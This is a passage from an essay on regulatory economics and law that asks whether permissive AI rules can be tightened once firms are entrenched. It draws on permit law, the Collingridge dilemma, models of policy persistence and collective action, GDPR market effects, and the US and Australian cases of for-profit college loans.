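# Whether Permissive AI Rules Can Be Tightened Once Companies Are Entrenched

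## What does it mean to tighten a permissive regime?

In Estonia, drug wholesalers used to own many of the pharmacies they supplied. Parliament required that pharmacists own the pharmacies by April 2020 and that no wholesaler keep a shareholding or a controlling influence. Nearly four years later, the Estonian Competition Authority reported in *The pharmacy reform has not increased competition on the pharmaceutical sales market* (2024) that pharmacists now owned the pharmacies, but that supply, franchise and sublease contracts still tied the pharmacies to their former owners. Two wholesalers held more than 80% of the wholesale market, and both had gained share.

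Governments often let a new industry start under a permissive regime, a set of rules under which firms may enter and operate with few conditions and little checking. They can have good reasons for this, since nobody yet knows what the harms will be and heavy rules might stifle something useful. The plan, stated or not, is to tighten the regime later by adding binding duties, limits or penalties for firms already operating. By then those firms are incumbents, established in the market, and may be strong enough to stop the change or, as in Estonia, to survive it. Whether this usually happens, or only under certain conditions, now matters a good deal for AI. Generative AI spread faster than policy developed, as *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes, and many of its risks became apparent only once the systems were in wide use. Older industries such as for-profit education,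 telecoms and pharmacy have a longer record to learn from.

### How a permission to operate works

Most control over who may enter an industry rests on a statute that forbids an activity and empowers an agency to lift the ban for those who qualify. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a permit in roughly these terms, and adds that the agency must have some discretion and that courts must be able to review its decisions. In US federal law, a "license" covers almost any form of permission, including permits, certificates, registrations, charters and even statutory exemptions (*Administrative Procedure Act*, National Archives text).

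The default matters most. Biber and Ruhl describe a spectrum that runs from exemption, where a firm needs no permission, through general permits and then specific permits, to outright prohibition. Under a general permit, the agency announces in advance that anyone who meets certain requirements may go ahead, and the activity stays lawful until the agency withdraws its approval. Under a specific permit, the agency studies each applicant's case, and the activity stays unlawful until the agency approves it. The Administrative Conference of the United States, in *Designing Federal Permitting Programs* (2015), uses the same division in its advice to federal agencies.

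An exemption and a very light general permit look much alike at first, since a firm can start work under either without asking anyone. But an agency cannot later single out an exempt firm and bring it back under regulation, whereas a general permit keeps the activity under the agency's supervision, and its terms can include demands for information, closer scrutiny and conditions on performance. A government that expects to tighten its rules therefore gives up more control by exempting an industry than by issuing a light general permit.

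A regime is permissive when entry is easy, conditions are few, checking is weak and permission does not expire. Entry may require only a notice of intent, where the firm tells the agency what it plans to do and proceeds unless the agency moves to stop it. Weak checking can hamper enforcement because, as Biber and Ruhl point out, an agency that issues a general permit with no reporting duty does not know who is doing the activity, or therefore whom it could act against.

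Expiry is the least conspicuous of these features, but perhaps the most useful for later reform. General permits under the US Clean Water Act's pollution programme last five years, and the agency can let one lapse without following any procedure. Revoking a general permit under the same Act's programme for filling wetlands requires a public hearing. Under the European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), by contrast, an authorisation has no end date unless one of three exceptions applies, such as when the public interest limits the number available. The directive covers many service trades, but not telecoms or healthcare.

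Biber and Ruhl recommend general permits where the risk of harm is low and varies little from case to case, and specific permits where the risk and its variation are both high. This advice is hard to follow for a new industry, because nobody can yet measure the risk or how much it varies. Biber and Ruhl also warn agencies against choosing general permits only because the regulated parties object to specific ones, since that resistance can weaken the substantive standards as well as reduce the paperwork. So a permissive regime may reflect a judgement about harm or a political bargain in which the industry already had some influence.

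### Where entrenchment comes from

Incumbents are entrenched when their money, their legal rights or their users' dependence on them makes a rule change difficult or unlikely. A firm can have one of these sources of entrenchment without the others.

Political strength is the most familiar form of entrenchment. *Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) divides it into four parts: how many votes there are in the industry and its value chain, how sympathetic the public is to its message, how much money it has, and whether its voters live where the electoral system makes their votes count. Market size does not guarantee all four, and a very valuable company with a small workforce in one city could be weak on everything except money. But money can still buy considerable influence. The cryptocurrency industry used the market valuations of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in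 the 2024 US election cycle.

A licence gives its holder legal rights. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a US agency that wants to withdraw a licence must normally first give the holder written notice of the conduct at issue and a chance to comply. The exceptions are wilful violations and cases where public health, interest or safety requires faster action. If the holder applies for renewal on time, a licence for a continuing activity remains valid until the agency decides, even after its expiry date. These protections are modest, because they slow an agency acting against one firm but do not stop Congress from changing the rules for every firm. A long licence with guaranteed terms would give an incumbent much stronger grounds to sue.

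The remaining source is dependence, which arises when users or the state cannot easily do without the incumbent. It can build up without any lobbying. Collingridge, a technology theorist whose dilemma is discussed below, described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, which Genus and Stirling retell in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Planners assume generous growth in demand, just in case, and expand the existing supply system to match. Consumers adjust to plentiful power, demand rises, and the forecast looks right. Efficiency or smaller local plants then look like the risky choice, because planners count only a shortage as an error. A state that relies on a few companies for an essential service is similarly constrained, because it can hardly threaten to close them.

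Each source of entrenchment needs a different remedy. A rival interest group can offset a firm's political strength. Governments can deal with many legal rights by compensating the holders or waiting for the rights to expire. These measures do little about dependence, which requires an alternative supplier or a transition long enough for users to switch. The sources also reinforce one another, since customers who rely on a firm are also voters and can add to its political strength.

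Entrenchment is easy to confuse with regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. In the classic statement of capture, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries as a rule acquire regulation, which then operates mainly for their benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies the argument to AI, where technology moves fast, companies know more than regulators do, and resources are concentrated. In Stigler's model, incumbents may *want* strict rules because they keep rivals out. The economics of permits partly supports this. Biber and Ruhl note that much of the cost of a permit is fixed, which weighs most on small firms, and that renewing is cheaper than applying for the first time. Specialists on AI policy have tended to fear instead that capture would bring weak rules or none. That was the concern in most of the 17 interviews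 Wei, Ezell and colleagues held for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), though most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at that time.

Wei and colleagues define capture broadly, as any policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers, including legislators. Much entrenchment would count as capture under that definition. A narrower definition, limited to influence on the regulator, is more useful for thinking about delay, because even an honest, energetic regulator can face an entrenched industry. A court may rule against the regulator, the legislature may withhold powers, or the regulator may be afraid to interrupt a service. A regulator can also be far too friendly to a young industry that is not yet entrenched. A remedy for one problem can worsen the other. For example, Callander suggests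 having an independent agency regulate AI, which would be better protected from political pressure than a legislature, but concedes that the industry might then capture the agency.

### Five ways a reform can end

Attempts at tightening end in one of five ways, or in some mixture of them.

| Outcome | What happens to the proposal | What incumbents do next |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | It never takes effect, whether the legislature drops it or a court stops it | Carry on as before |
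| Diluted | It takes effect with weaker duties, narrower scope or smaller penalties than its sponsors proposed | Adjust a little |
| Passed with existing firms exempted | It binds newcomers, while firms or products already in the market escape it for a time or for good (grandfathering) | Carry on, with new rivals carrying costs that they do not |
| Passed but evaded | It binds incumbents on paper | Comply in form and keep the old conduct or control by other means |
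| Effective | It binds incumbents in practice | Change the conduct that the reform aimed at, and do not drift back |

A law is diluted if it is weaker than what its sponsors proposed. Sponsors sometimes ask for more than they expect to get, so a diluted law can still be strict. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues about typical attempts to dilute the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, while it was being negotiated. They said industry pressed for a wide exemption for open-source models and a higher threshold of computing power before a model counted as advanced. Such technical-looking changes can decide which companies the law covers.

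Passing a statute shows little more than that the text of the law has changed. Estonia would count as a success by that measure. Industry can also shape how strictly officials enforce a rule and how the government sets up the institution in charge of it, and Wei and colleagues look for capture in both. Formal participation can mislead in the same way. Michael Frank, in CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, describes a voluntary US government scheme for sharing information about cyber threats. Many companies signed up, but according to a 2020 inspector general's report, few of them had shared anything useful. A voluntary scheme doesn't test how a binding law would work, but a legislature that measured the scheme's success by enrolment would have made the same mistake as one that counted statutes.

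Counting new statutes also understates tightening, because regulators can tighten rules without one. Frank notes that US agencies had begun stretching their existing powers to cover AI while Congress was still holding forums.

A better test is whether, some years later, incumbents behave differently in line with the reform's stated aim. The Estonian authority did this when it examined contracts, leases and market shares as well as the ownership register. The number of years matters, because a reform that looks blocked after two years may look different after ten. Reviewing US environmental regulation in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson (2016) observes that advocates of control often lose the first round or two and then gain ground as the harm grows and the remedies improve.

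### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard account of why regulation is hard to time comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but knows too little about the harms to justify doing so. But, in a sentence that Genus and Stirling quote, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Writers on AI often mention this alongside the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change, but the two are different. A parliament that could legislate overnight would solve the pacing problem, but it would still know too little about a new technology's harms to decide what to put in the law.

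Collingridge wrote more about the entrenchment of technologies than of companies. He used "control cost" to mean the cost of remedying a decision that turns out to be mistaken, and he expected it to be high for technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle. In a passage reproduced in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), he wrote that by the time people discover a technology's harm, it is often woven into the economy and social life. This is largely what the previous pages called dependence, and his remedies address it. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring small units with low fixed costs, and deciding in small steps that are easy to reverse. He also discussed power, notably when he complained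 that experts serve the large organisations that commission them, but Genus and Stirling find that he gives little guidance on how the people affected could gain influence over decisions when power is so unequal.

Incumbents make the later half of the dilemma worse. A power station makes changing course more expensive once it is built, but the company that owns it also has a reason to make change harder still and, as it grows, the means to do so. In Callander's version, which builds on formal models of learning and delay, policymakers learn about harms mostly by watching an industry operate, and the growth that reveals those harms also increases the industry's political power. Policymakers may learn what to do at about the time they lose the ability to do it. In Collingridge's original account, waiting gives a government more knowledge but makes correction more expensive, and a determined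 government could still choose to correct the problem. Once incumbents are entrenched, there may be no majority willing to do so.

Entrenchment of this kind does not require a new technology. Pharmacies and colleges are old institutions, and a legislature can understand what may go wrong in them without waiting for a scientific discovery. Their history is therefore a fair test of the control half of the dilemma but a poor test of the knowledge half. Both halves apply to AI, so the older cases that look encouraging may overstate the chances of tightening AI rules.

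Still, the dilemma is only a tendency. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge himself did not think it insurmountable. Parson's reading of forty years of environmental and safety regulation is fairly optimistic, because control usually lagged but then caught up. Cars did get cleaner, though the cleanup began only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. Regulation worked best where technologies, even new ones, caused harm in familiar ways, and in fields such as civil aviation, where a limited number of competent operators built precaution into equipment and routine. But Parson counts catching up as success only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

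Regulation did worse where scientists had only just identified how a technology caused harm, where the harm depended on how people used the technology, and where a single name covered a loose collection of capabilities. Parson put artificial intelligence in the last group. Rules for such a loosely defined technology easily cover harmless activities or miss dangerous ones, and developers can avoid a fixed legal boundary by making a series of small technical changes.

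## Why would an industry become harder to regulate as it grows?

In April 2025, Callander, who teaches at Stanford's business school, described regulating a new industry as a race in which policymakers try to learn what rules they need before the industry becomes an interest group strong enough to stop them. His account offers a reason why a legislature might fail to vote to correct a technology even when it could afford to, which the rising costs in Collingridge's dilemma do not explain.

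### The race between learning and power

If everyone already understood the harms, a legislature could set good rules while the industry was still small and weak. Callander acknowledges that laboratory tests reveal some harms of a new technology, but policymakers mostly have to let the industry grow to find out what to regulate. The firms may know more than officials, but because they hope to profit, they have little reason to share bad news. In a model Callander built with a co-author, officials find it hard to extract this information, and harder still when more firms compete.

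As an industry grows, it can also usually deliver more votes, whether directly or through donations, organisation or a persuasive message. Elected officials need votes, so they listen to groups that can deliver them. They can safely ignore people who don't know about an issue or wouldn't change their vote over it.

Callander identifies four ingredients of political power: numbers, message, money and geographic coverage. How fast policymakers lose control of an industry depends on which of these is growing. A manufacturer that opens plants in forty electoral districts gains workers and coverage with each plant, but a growing software company may gain little besides money.

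Callander adds that politics can lock in the technical approach of the earliest firms. The first companies in a market are also the first to build political connections, which they can use against competitors as well as regulators, for instance by lobbying for technical standards that suit their own method. A newcomer who expects this has a reason to compete using the established method. Other approaches then remain unexplored, including some that might have been safer, and a regulator who later finds a fault in the dominant method may have no developed alternative. Lock-in can also arise because people get better at whatever they practise most, which has some benefit, but Callander sees none in political lock-in.

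His chapter is a few pages long, with no formal model and almost no data apart from the cryptocurrency industry's campaign spending. It describes a plausible mechanism but doesn't estimate how fast the race proceeds. The following illustration uses invented numbers to show why the speed matters.

Suppose the government can tighten the rules until the industry's political power has doubled three times, to eight times its starting level. That gives it three years if the industry's power doubles every year, and six if it doubles every two years. Now suppose convincing evidence of harm takes four years to appear. In the fast case, the evidence arrives a year too late, when the industry is sixteen times as powerful as at the start. In the slow case, the industry is only four times as powerful, and the government has two years left to act. Making the government resistant enough to prevail until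 the industry's power had grown sixteenfold would add only one more doubling, or one extra year in the fast case.

The four years are fixed in the illustration, but Callander assumes that learning depends on growth. If the evidence appears once the industry has grown fourfold, it arrives after two years in the fast case and four in the slow case, and both governments receive it in time. Slower growth still helps because some steps take the same time however fast the industry grows. If a parliament needs two more years to draft and pass a law, the law passes after four years in the fast case, which is too late, and after six in the slow case, which is just in time. Slower growth helps in the same way when illnesses take years to develop.

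### Why firms fight harder after they have invested

Growth gives an industry the means to resist regulation, and it also tends to give the industry more to defend. Coate and Morris (1995) explain the second effect in *Policy Persistence*, with a model that the *American Economic Review* published in 1999. They wanted to know why policies outlive their justification, as when US farm support continued long after the farmers who received it had become richer than the taxpayers who paid for it. They thought the usual explanation, that beneficiaries form a lobby, was incomplete, because farmers who can lobby to keep a subsidy could presumably have lobbied to obtain it in the first place. If lobbying were the whole explanation, it would make no difference whether the subsidy had existed before.

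One explanation is that people spend money to take advantage of a policy and cannot get it back. Suppose a permissive rule is worth 10 to a group of firms, but they must first spend 7 on equipment to exploit it. Defeating a proposal for a strict rule costs 5. Before they invest, the permissive rule is worth only 3 to them after the cost of the equipment, so they would pay at most 3 to protect it, and they lose. After they invest, the 7 is gone whatever happens, so they would pay up to 10, and they win, even though their wealth and political skill have not changed.

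In the full model, a single firm chooses between two lines of business, and a government policy makes one of them more profitable. Switching between the lines costs *s*. A firm outside the favoured line values the policy at the extra profit minus *s*, because it would have to pay to move in. A firm already inside values it at the extra profit plus *s*, because losing the policy would force it to pay to move out. The firm inside would therefore pay 2*s* more for the policy than the firm outside. The worked example counts only the cost of moving in. If leaving the business would cost a further 2, the firms would pay up to 12 to keep the permissive rule. The politician would also accept a smaller contribution to keep the policy once changing it would waste resources, because Coate and Morris assume a politician who cares about the country's wealth as well as about contributions.

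Firms that expect to spend 5 defending something worth 10 would first spend 7 on equipment only if they also made money in the permissive years before the fight. If those years earn 4, the total return is 14 against a cost of 12. The first choice of rule can therefore determine the second, because under a strict rule from the beginning, the firms would have had no early earnings, would not have invested and would have had nothing to defend.

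Permissive rules should be harder to tighten where firms must make large investments that have no other use. If firms can switch at no cost, past policy has no influence on present policy. The mechanism can also preserve strict rules. Coate and Morris show that a lender who makes a loan conditional on reform can permanently change a country's policy, because firms have left the protected business by the time the condition ends. Firms that have paid to comply with a strict safety rule might likewise come to defend it.

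Under this model, a government that foresees the problem may also refuse a temporary policy that would benefit everyone, because it cannot promise that its successors will end the policy. A credible way to tighten the rules later would therefore help a young industry too, since without one a cautious government may never allow permissive rules at the start.

Coate and Morris acknowledge that their model relies on strong assumptions. Only the firm lobbies. If citizens could organise and bid against it, policies that reduce national wealth would not survive in the model. The politician must also be neither too honest nor too corrupt, since a perfectly public-spirited one would always refuse the firm and a completely corrupt one would always agree, whatever the firm had invested. When many firms benefit, each may leave the lobbying to the others, so none does enough.

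### Concentrated gains and scattered losses

The economist Mancur Olson had studied since the 1960s whether citizens organise and whether firms leave the work to each other. In his encyclopedia entry *collective action* (Olson, 2008), he gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imported crops. Each would get the higher price even if they paid nothing towards the campaign, and one farmer's dues would hardly affect the result. A sensible farmer may therefore keep the money, so a large group with a strong common interest may do nothing.

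Small groups find it easier to organize lobbying than large ones because each member receives a larger share of the benefit. If an industry has two equal firms, each receives half the benefit of any lobbying it pays for, which may be enough for it to act alone. With ten firms the share is a tenth, and with a million people it is a millionth. Suppose a light rule earns three companies $60 million a year between them and costs ten million customers $100 million. The rule does more harm than good, but each company has $20 million at stake and each customer has $10. Few customers will write to a legislator or hire a lobbyist over $10.

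A large group can overcome this by offering members something that outsiders don't get, which Olson calls a "selective incentive". Unions can make membership a condition of the job, farm organisations in the United States deduct their dues from the rebates farmers receive from cooperatives, and medical associations offer journals and referrals. Consumers have nothing comparable. Olson knew of no major country where most consumers belonged to an organisation that worked mainly for them. Firms that want to enter a closed market would be natural allies of a reformer, but they are nearly as badly placed as consumers.

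In Olson's theory, growth alone does not strengthen an industry. An industry that grows by adding hundreds of small firms becomes harder to organise, while one that consolidates into a few large firms becomes easier to organise, even if its total sales stay the same. One very large firm may be enough, because a member with far more at stake than the rest will pay for some lobbying itself, and the others will benefit for free. Olson also stresses that groups usually need a long time and some ingenious leadership to organise. A young industry may therefore remain poorly organised for years after it has become rich, which gives reformers more time than its revenue would suggest.

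### Owners who have already paid

Some of the fiercest defenders of a privilege are people who never profited from it. In *The Transitional Gains Trap*, Tullock (1975) tried to explain why many government programmes seem to do little for the industries they are supposed to help. The first beneficiaries gain, but the programme's value then becomes part of the price of whatever a person must own to benefit from it. Later owners have paid that price, so they earn no more than they would elsewhere, but they would still lose a lot if the programme ended.

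Taxi licensing is a standard example. Suppose a city caps the number of taxis, and each licence brings in an extra $10,000 a year as a result. If investors expect a 5% return, the licence will sell for about $200,000. People who received licences for free can sell them and keep the money. A driver who borrows to buy one earns only an ordinary return on the $200,000, and loses nearly all of that sum if the city lifts the cap. The driver's complaint is reasonable, and the city may be unable to recover the gain from the people who made it. Company shares can work the same way when buyers pay a higher price because they expect light rules to continue. Early investors sell at a profit, and a pension fund that bought later bears the loss when the rules tighten.

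Tullock (1986), in *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, applied the idea to South Carolina's state university. Its first students gained because few people had degrees. More people then enrolled until a degree was worth no more than going straight to work, so the university still cost the state money but no longer benefited its students. Even so, closing it would have hurt students halfway through a course. Tullock offers no figures for this argument. He also points out that people who had already graduated would gradually have gained from a closure, because their degrees would have become scarcer. Established holders of a privilege may therefore be happy to see it denied to newcomers, and a reformer who exempts them can turn opponents into supporters, though this reduces later competition.

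The size of the trap depends on how long buyers expect the privilege to last. Tullock makes this point about Alaska, which considered handing out its oil revenue in cash. People thinking of moving there would have valued the payments less if they doubted the payments would continue. In the taxi example, a buyer who knew the cap would end in five years would pay about $43,000 for the licence instead of $200,000, and would lose nothing when the cap ended on schedule. A government that lets everyone believe a permissive rule is permanent therefore increases the losses and anger that changing the rule will cause.

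### Growth also creates opponents

As an industry grows, it may also harm more people and take business from more rivals. Callander's model has only two competitors, and Coate and Morris leave organised opponents out of their main model. *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) examines an industry with a powerful rival.

Before 1925, American trucks worked almost entirely within cities. As engines and roads improved, they began to carry freight between cities, and by 1930 they carried about 4% of it. The railways noticed the competition early. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, and in some places the railways' influence was obvious. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

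Stigler compared weight limits across the states and found that they were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where long average rail journeys made trucks less of a threat to the railways, and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The comparison cannot prove who persuaded whom, and the road finding could simply be because heavy trucks do more damage to poor roads. Still, the fast-growing trucking industry became *more* regulated as it grew, because its growth threatened a stronger industry. It also gained allies among farmers who had come to rely on trucks.

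The window for tightening rules closes as the industry gains strength relative to everyone else, so opponents change the arithmetic in both of the earlier examples. If a rival industry is willing to spend 6 in support of the strict rule, the incumbents need to spend 11 to defeat it, and with only 10 at stake they lose. In the timing example, suppose the industry's power doubles every year while its opponents' power doubles every two years. The industry's advantage then takes six years, rather than three, to grow eightfold.

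But Olson's theory suggests that some opponents will be more effective than others. The victims are usually numerous and scattered, so they may achieve little until an existing organisation takes up their cause. A few large companies that are losing business can organise quickly, but they will press for rules that help them, as the railways did, rather than rules that protect the travelling public. A reformer who depends on a rival industry may therefore get a strict law that addresses the wrong problem.

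Small companies can also have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest 3.8%. Stigler took this as typical of industries with many firms. Such an industry may be unable to unite against a new rule, or may split over who should be exempt.

### Strict rules can protect incumbents too

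Incumbents may welcome strict rules that keep rivals out, so the danger of delay doesn't by itself justify regulating early and strictly. Stigler's article gives several examples of such protection. By his figures, the US refiners who benefited from the oil quotas would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion a year in cash, yet the government chose quotas that cost consumers $5 billion. His explanation is that refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, also protected incumbents and had not allowed a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

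Stigler claimed too much, and an anniversary essay in ProMarket lists this first among his article's five core weaknesses. Even he allowed that some regulation plainly hurts the regulated industry. The economist Sam Peltzman holds a milder view, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises. He argues that rules may improve health or safety overall and still reduce competition, because large firms can more easily bear the cost of compliance. His examples are the trials that US law requires for new drugs and the 2010 banking reforms, after which many smaller banks closed.

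The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how companies collect and share personal data, offers a rare chance to measure this effect. EU countries began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) visited more than 27,000 popular websites repeatedly during 2018 and recorded which outside technology companies, or vendors, each site used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. They visited the sites through a connection that made them appear to be in France.

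One week after enforcement began, the sites were using 15% fewer vendors. But they had mostly kept the biggest ones, and concentration among vendors had risen by 17%. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained the most. The increase did not depend on whether a site asked its visitors for consent, so it probably came from the sites' own choices rather than from users trusting familiar names. The sites may have decided that small vendors were not worth the legal risk.

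Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of the year and persisted only in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. Johnson and colleagues reported in their 2022 working paper that concentration there was still 6.3% higher, after an initial jump of about 25%. It is hard to know why the other changes faded, because websites had been adding vendors for years and the researchers had no clean comparison group without the law. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have become less cautious. Stronger enforcement could have made the increase in concentration last, or it could have forced Google and Facebook to change as well.

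The study therefore supports a limited version of the objection. A strict rule helped the largest firms for a few months, and for longer in one category. But the study did not examine their political power, and the GDPR applied to an industry that was already mature and dominated by two companies. Under an earlier rule, the incumbents would be smaller, but so would their challengers, who might be even less able to afford compliance.

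Early rules can also lock in a technology without any lobbying. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) give the example of nuclear power in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*. In the 1950s researchers were studying dozens of reactor types. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and light water reactors came to dominate worldwide, although even at the time experts did not consider them the most promising design for either safety or efficiency. This resembles the lock-in that Callander fears, but Bryan and Teodoridis blame regulators who acted on limited knowledge. They also point out that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act ran to more than 100 pages without mentioning large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A legislature that rushes to act before companies are entrenched may therefore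 adopt the wrong rule and not get another good opportunity to correct it.

### When is it wise to wait?

A government can delay regulation and let the industry spread in the meantime, or it can hold the industry back while it learns about the risks. Two economic models of AI adoption support different choices, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about where knowledge comes from.

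In Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, it comes with time. Each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Society gradually becomes more confident as years pass without a disaster, and it learns at the same rate whether adoption is wide or narrow. A sector should adopt the new technology only when

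gain from using it now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss from being stuck with it

where *μ* is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would strike if so, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back. In their illustration the starting values are 20%, 5% and 50%, which multiply to half a percent a year. That looks small, but the loss continues for ever. After twenty quiet years *μ* would have fallen from 20% to about 8%, and more sectors could safely adopt. The best path starts slowly and speeds up, and complete adoption takes about 40 years.

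Acemoglu and Lensman find that a more productive technology should spread more slowly. When they raise its growth rate from 2.6% to 3.8% a year, complete adoption takes almost 60 years. They assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when misused, so faster growth means larger future harm. For the most dangerous sector, the loss from being stuck with the technology is roughly 340 times the sector's initial yearly output in the slower case and about 2,050 times in the faster one. Much of that increase comes from 3.8% being very close to the model's 4% discount rate, so the exact number of years shouldn't be taken too seriously. The result also reverses for sectors where the possible damage is smaller than the benefit. The case for gradual adoption is more reliable than the dates, as is the finding that private firms adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the harm.

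Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that officials discover harm only through use. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering it in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. He compares cases where adoption can and cannot be undone. The table shows how being able to learn affects first-period adoption. "Optimistic" officials are those who already expect the benefits to exceed the harm.

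| How officials learn | If adoption can be undone | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Through real-world use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| Through tests, without wide use | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; no change for pessimists |

Officials who think a technology is probably harmful might still allow it if they can withdraw it later. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and the harm, if it exists, is 2. Officials think harm is 60% likely, and they value the second period at 90% of the first. Full adoption has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period, but it reveals whether the technology is harmful. If it is harmful, they withdraw it. If it is safe, they keep it and gain 1 in the second period, and the 40% chance of that gain is worth 0.36 today. Adoption is therefore worth 0.16 overall, so they should go ahead.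 If they could not withdraw a harmful technology, adoption would have an expected loss of 0.38.

The right assumption about learning depends on the kind of harm. Officials can screen drugs and many physical products before sale. Gans thinks tests work less well when the harm depends on how people respond, as with a social media algorithm that seems harmless at first and changes behaviour only later. Acemoglu and Lensman reply in part that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, though they acknowledge that early use might help society learn. Most new technologies probably have harms of both kinds, which is a reason to test some uses strictly and allow freer trials of others.

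Neither model includes the political problem. Both treat the chance of reversal as a property of the technology, and Gans says that concentration of political power is outside the scope of his paper. For Callander, the chance of reversal falls as the industry grows. A government that takes Gans's advice to adopt quickly because adoption can be undone may then find that the industry it has created blocks any attempt to undo it. Whether a permissive start is worthwhile therefore depends on the government's future strength as well as on the technology. In the example above, full adoption is worthwhile only if the government has at least a 70% chance of still being able to act when it finds the harm.

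In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans has since argued for small-scale experiments, so that people can find harms while the damage can still be limited. Small trials would also give an industry less money and fewer dependent users to help it resist later rules. But in his own model, a trial that covers a tenth of the economy has only a one-in-ten chance of revealing a real harm in the first period.

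## Why were for-profit colleges curbed slowly in the United States and quickly in Australia?

The United States and Australia both let students use public loans to attend for-profit colleges, and both relaxed the conditions on those loans. In each country, many students ended up in debt for courses that did little for them. Australia loosened its vocational loan scheme in 2012 and closed it to new students from 2017. The US Department of Education first proposed a test of the colleges' results in 2010, but under the version it completed in 2026, no course can lose access to student loans before the 2028–29 academic year.

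### How federal aid pays for-profit colleges

US students pay for college partly with federal loans and with Pell Grants, which go mainly to students from low-income families. The government sends the money to the college, which deducts tuition. The college keeps that tuition even if the course doesn't lead to a job and the student can't repay the loan. The student still owes the debt, and the taxpayer loses whatever is not repaid.

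Congress gave for-profit colleges full access to this aid in 1972, on condition that they "prepare students for gainful employment in a recognized occupation". The *Gainful Employment Memo*, by the US higher-education policy institute PNPI, says lawmakers were already worried that most of these schools had no experience handling public grants. The condition covers nearly all programmes at for-profit colleges, plus certificate courses at public and non-profit ones. The department left "gainful employment" largely undefined for almost four decades.

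Meanwhile, Congress and the Education Department weakened other safeguards. In 1998 Congress let for-profit colleges take up to 90% of their revenue from federal student aid, up from 85%. In 2002 the department listed twelve kinds of payment to recruiters that it would allow, despite a ban on paying them for each student they enrolled. In 2006 Congress dropped a rule that had denied aid to colleges teaching mostly at a distance, which opened the way for large online colleges. Enrolment at for-profit colleges grew from about 550,000 in 1998 to 1.8 million in 2008. Online teaching would probably have spread anyway, so the looser rules can't explain all of this growth.

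### The gainful employment rule

From 2010 the department tried to define the phrase by comparing graduates' loan payments with their earnings or their discretionary income (earnings above 150% of the federal poverty line).

| Version | Test for each programme | What happened | Programmes that lost aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 proposal | Aid ends if the loan repayment rate is below 35% and payments exceed both 12% of earnings and 30% of discretionary income; limits on programmes just above this level | The department weakened it after intense lobbying | None, as it never took effect |
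| 2011 rule | Repayment rate of at least 35%, or payments of at most 12% of earnings or 30% of discretionary income; aid ends after three failures in four years | A federal judge struck it down in 2012 | None |
| 2014 rule | Payments below 8% of earnings or 20% of discretionary income, with a warning zone up to 12% or 30%; aid ends after two failures in three years or four years in the zone | The department stopped carrying it out in 2017 and repealed it in 2019 | None |
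| 2023 rule | The 8% or 20% debt test without a warning zone, plus earnings above those of the state's high-school graduates; aid ends after failing the same test twice in three years | A court upheld it in October 2025, and the 2026 rule replaces it | None by July 2025, when Congress passed its own test |

Suppose a programme's typical graduate earns $35,000, of which $17,500 is discretionary, and pays $3,850 a year on loans. The payments are 11% of earnings and 22% of discretionary income. The programme would have passed under the 2011 rule, entered the warning zone under the 2014 rule and failed under the 2023 rule. Under the 2026 rule, which has no debt test, it would pass again if high-school graduates earned less than $35,000.

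The industry fought the 2010 proposal inside the party that had made it. Lichtblau (2011), in *With Lobbying Blitz, For-Profit Colleges Diluted New Rules*, reported for the New York Times that the colleges spent more than $16 million, much of it on Democrats with close ties to the White House. Their representatives met officials more than two dozen times. The final rule postponed the penalties from 2012 to 2015 and cut the share of schools initially facing them from an estimated 16% to at most 5%. Cass Sunstein, who oversaw rule-making at the White House, told Lichtblau that the "haranguing had zero effect" and that officials had listened to reasonable arguments. Robert Shireman, who had helped shape the proposal, thought politics had helped weaken it. Outsiders cannot separate the effect of the arguments from that of the politics, but the consumer groups knew they could not match the colleges'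 money or lobbyists, much as Olson's argument would predict.

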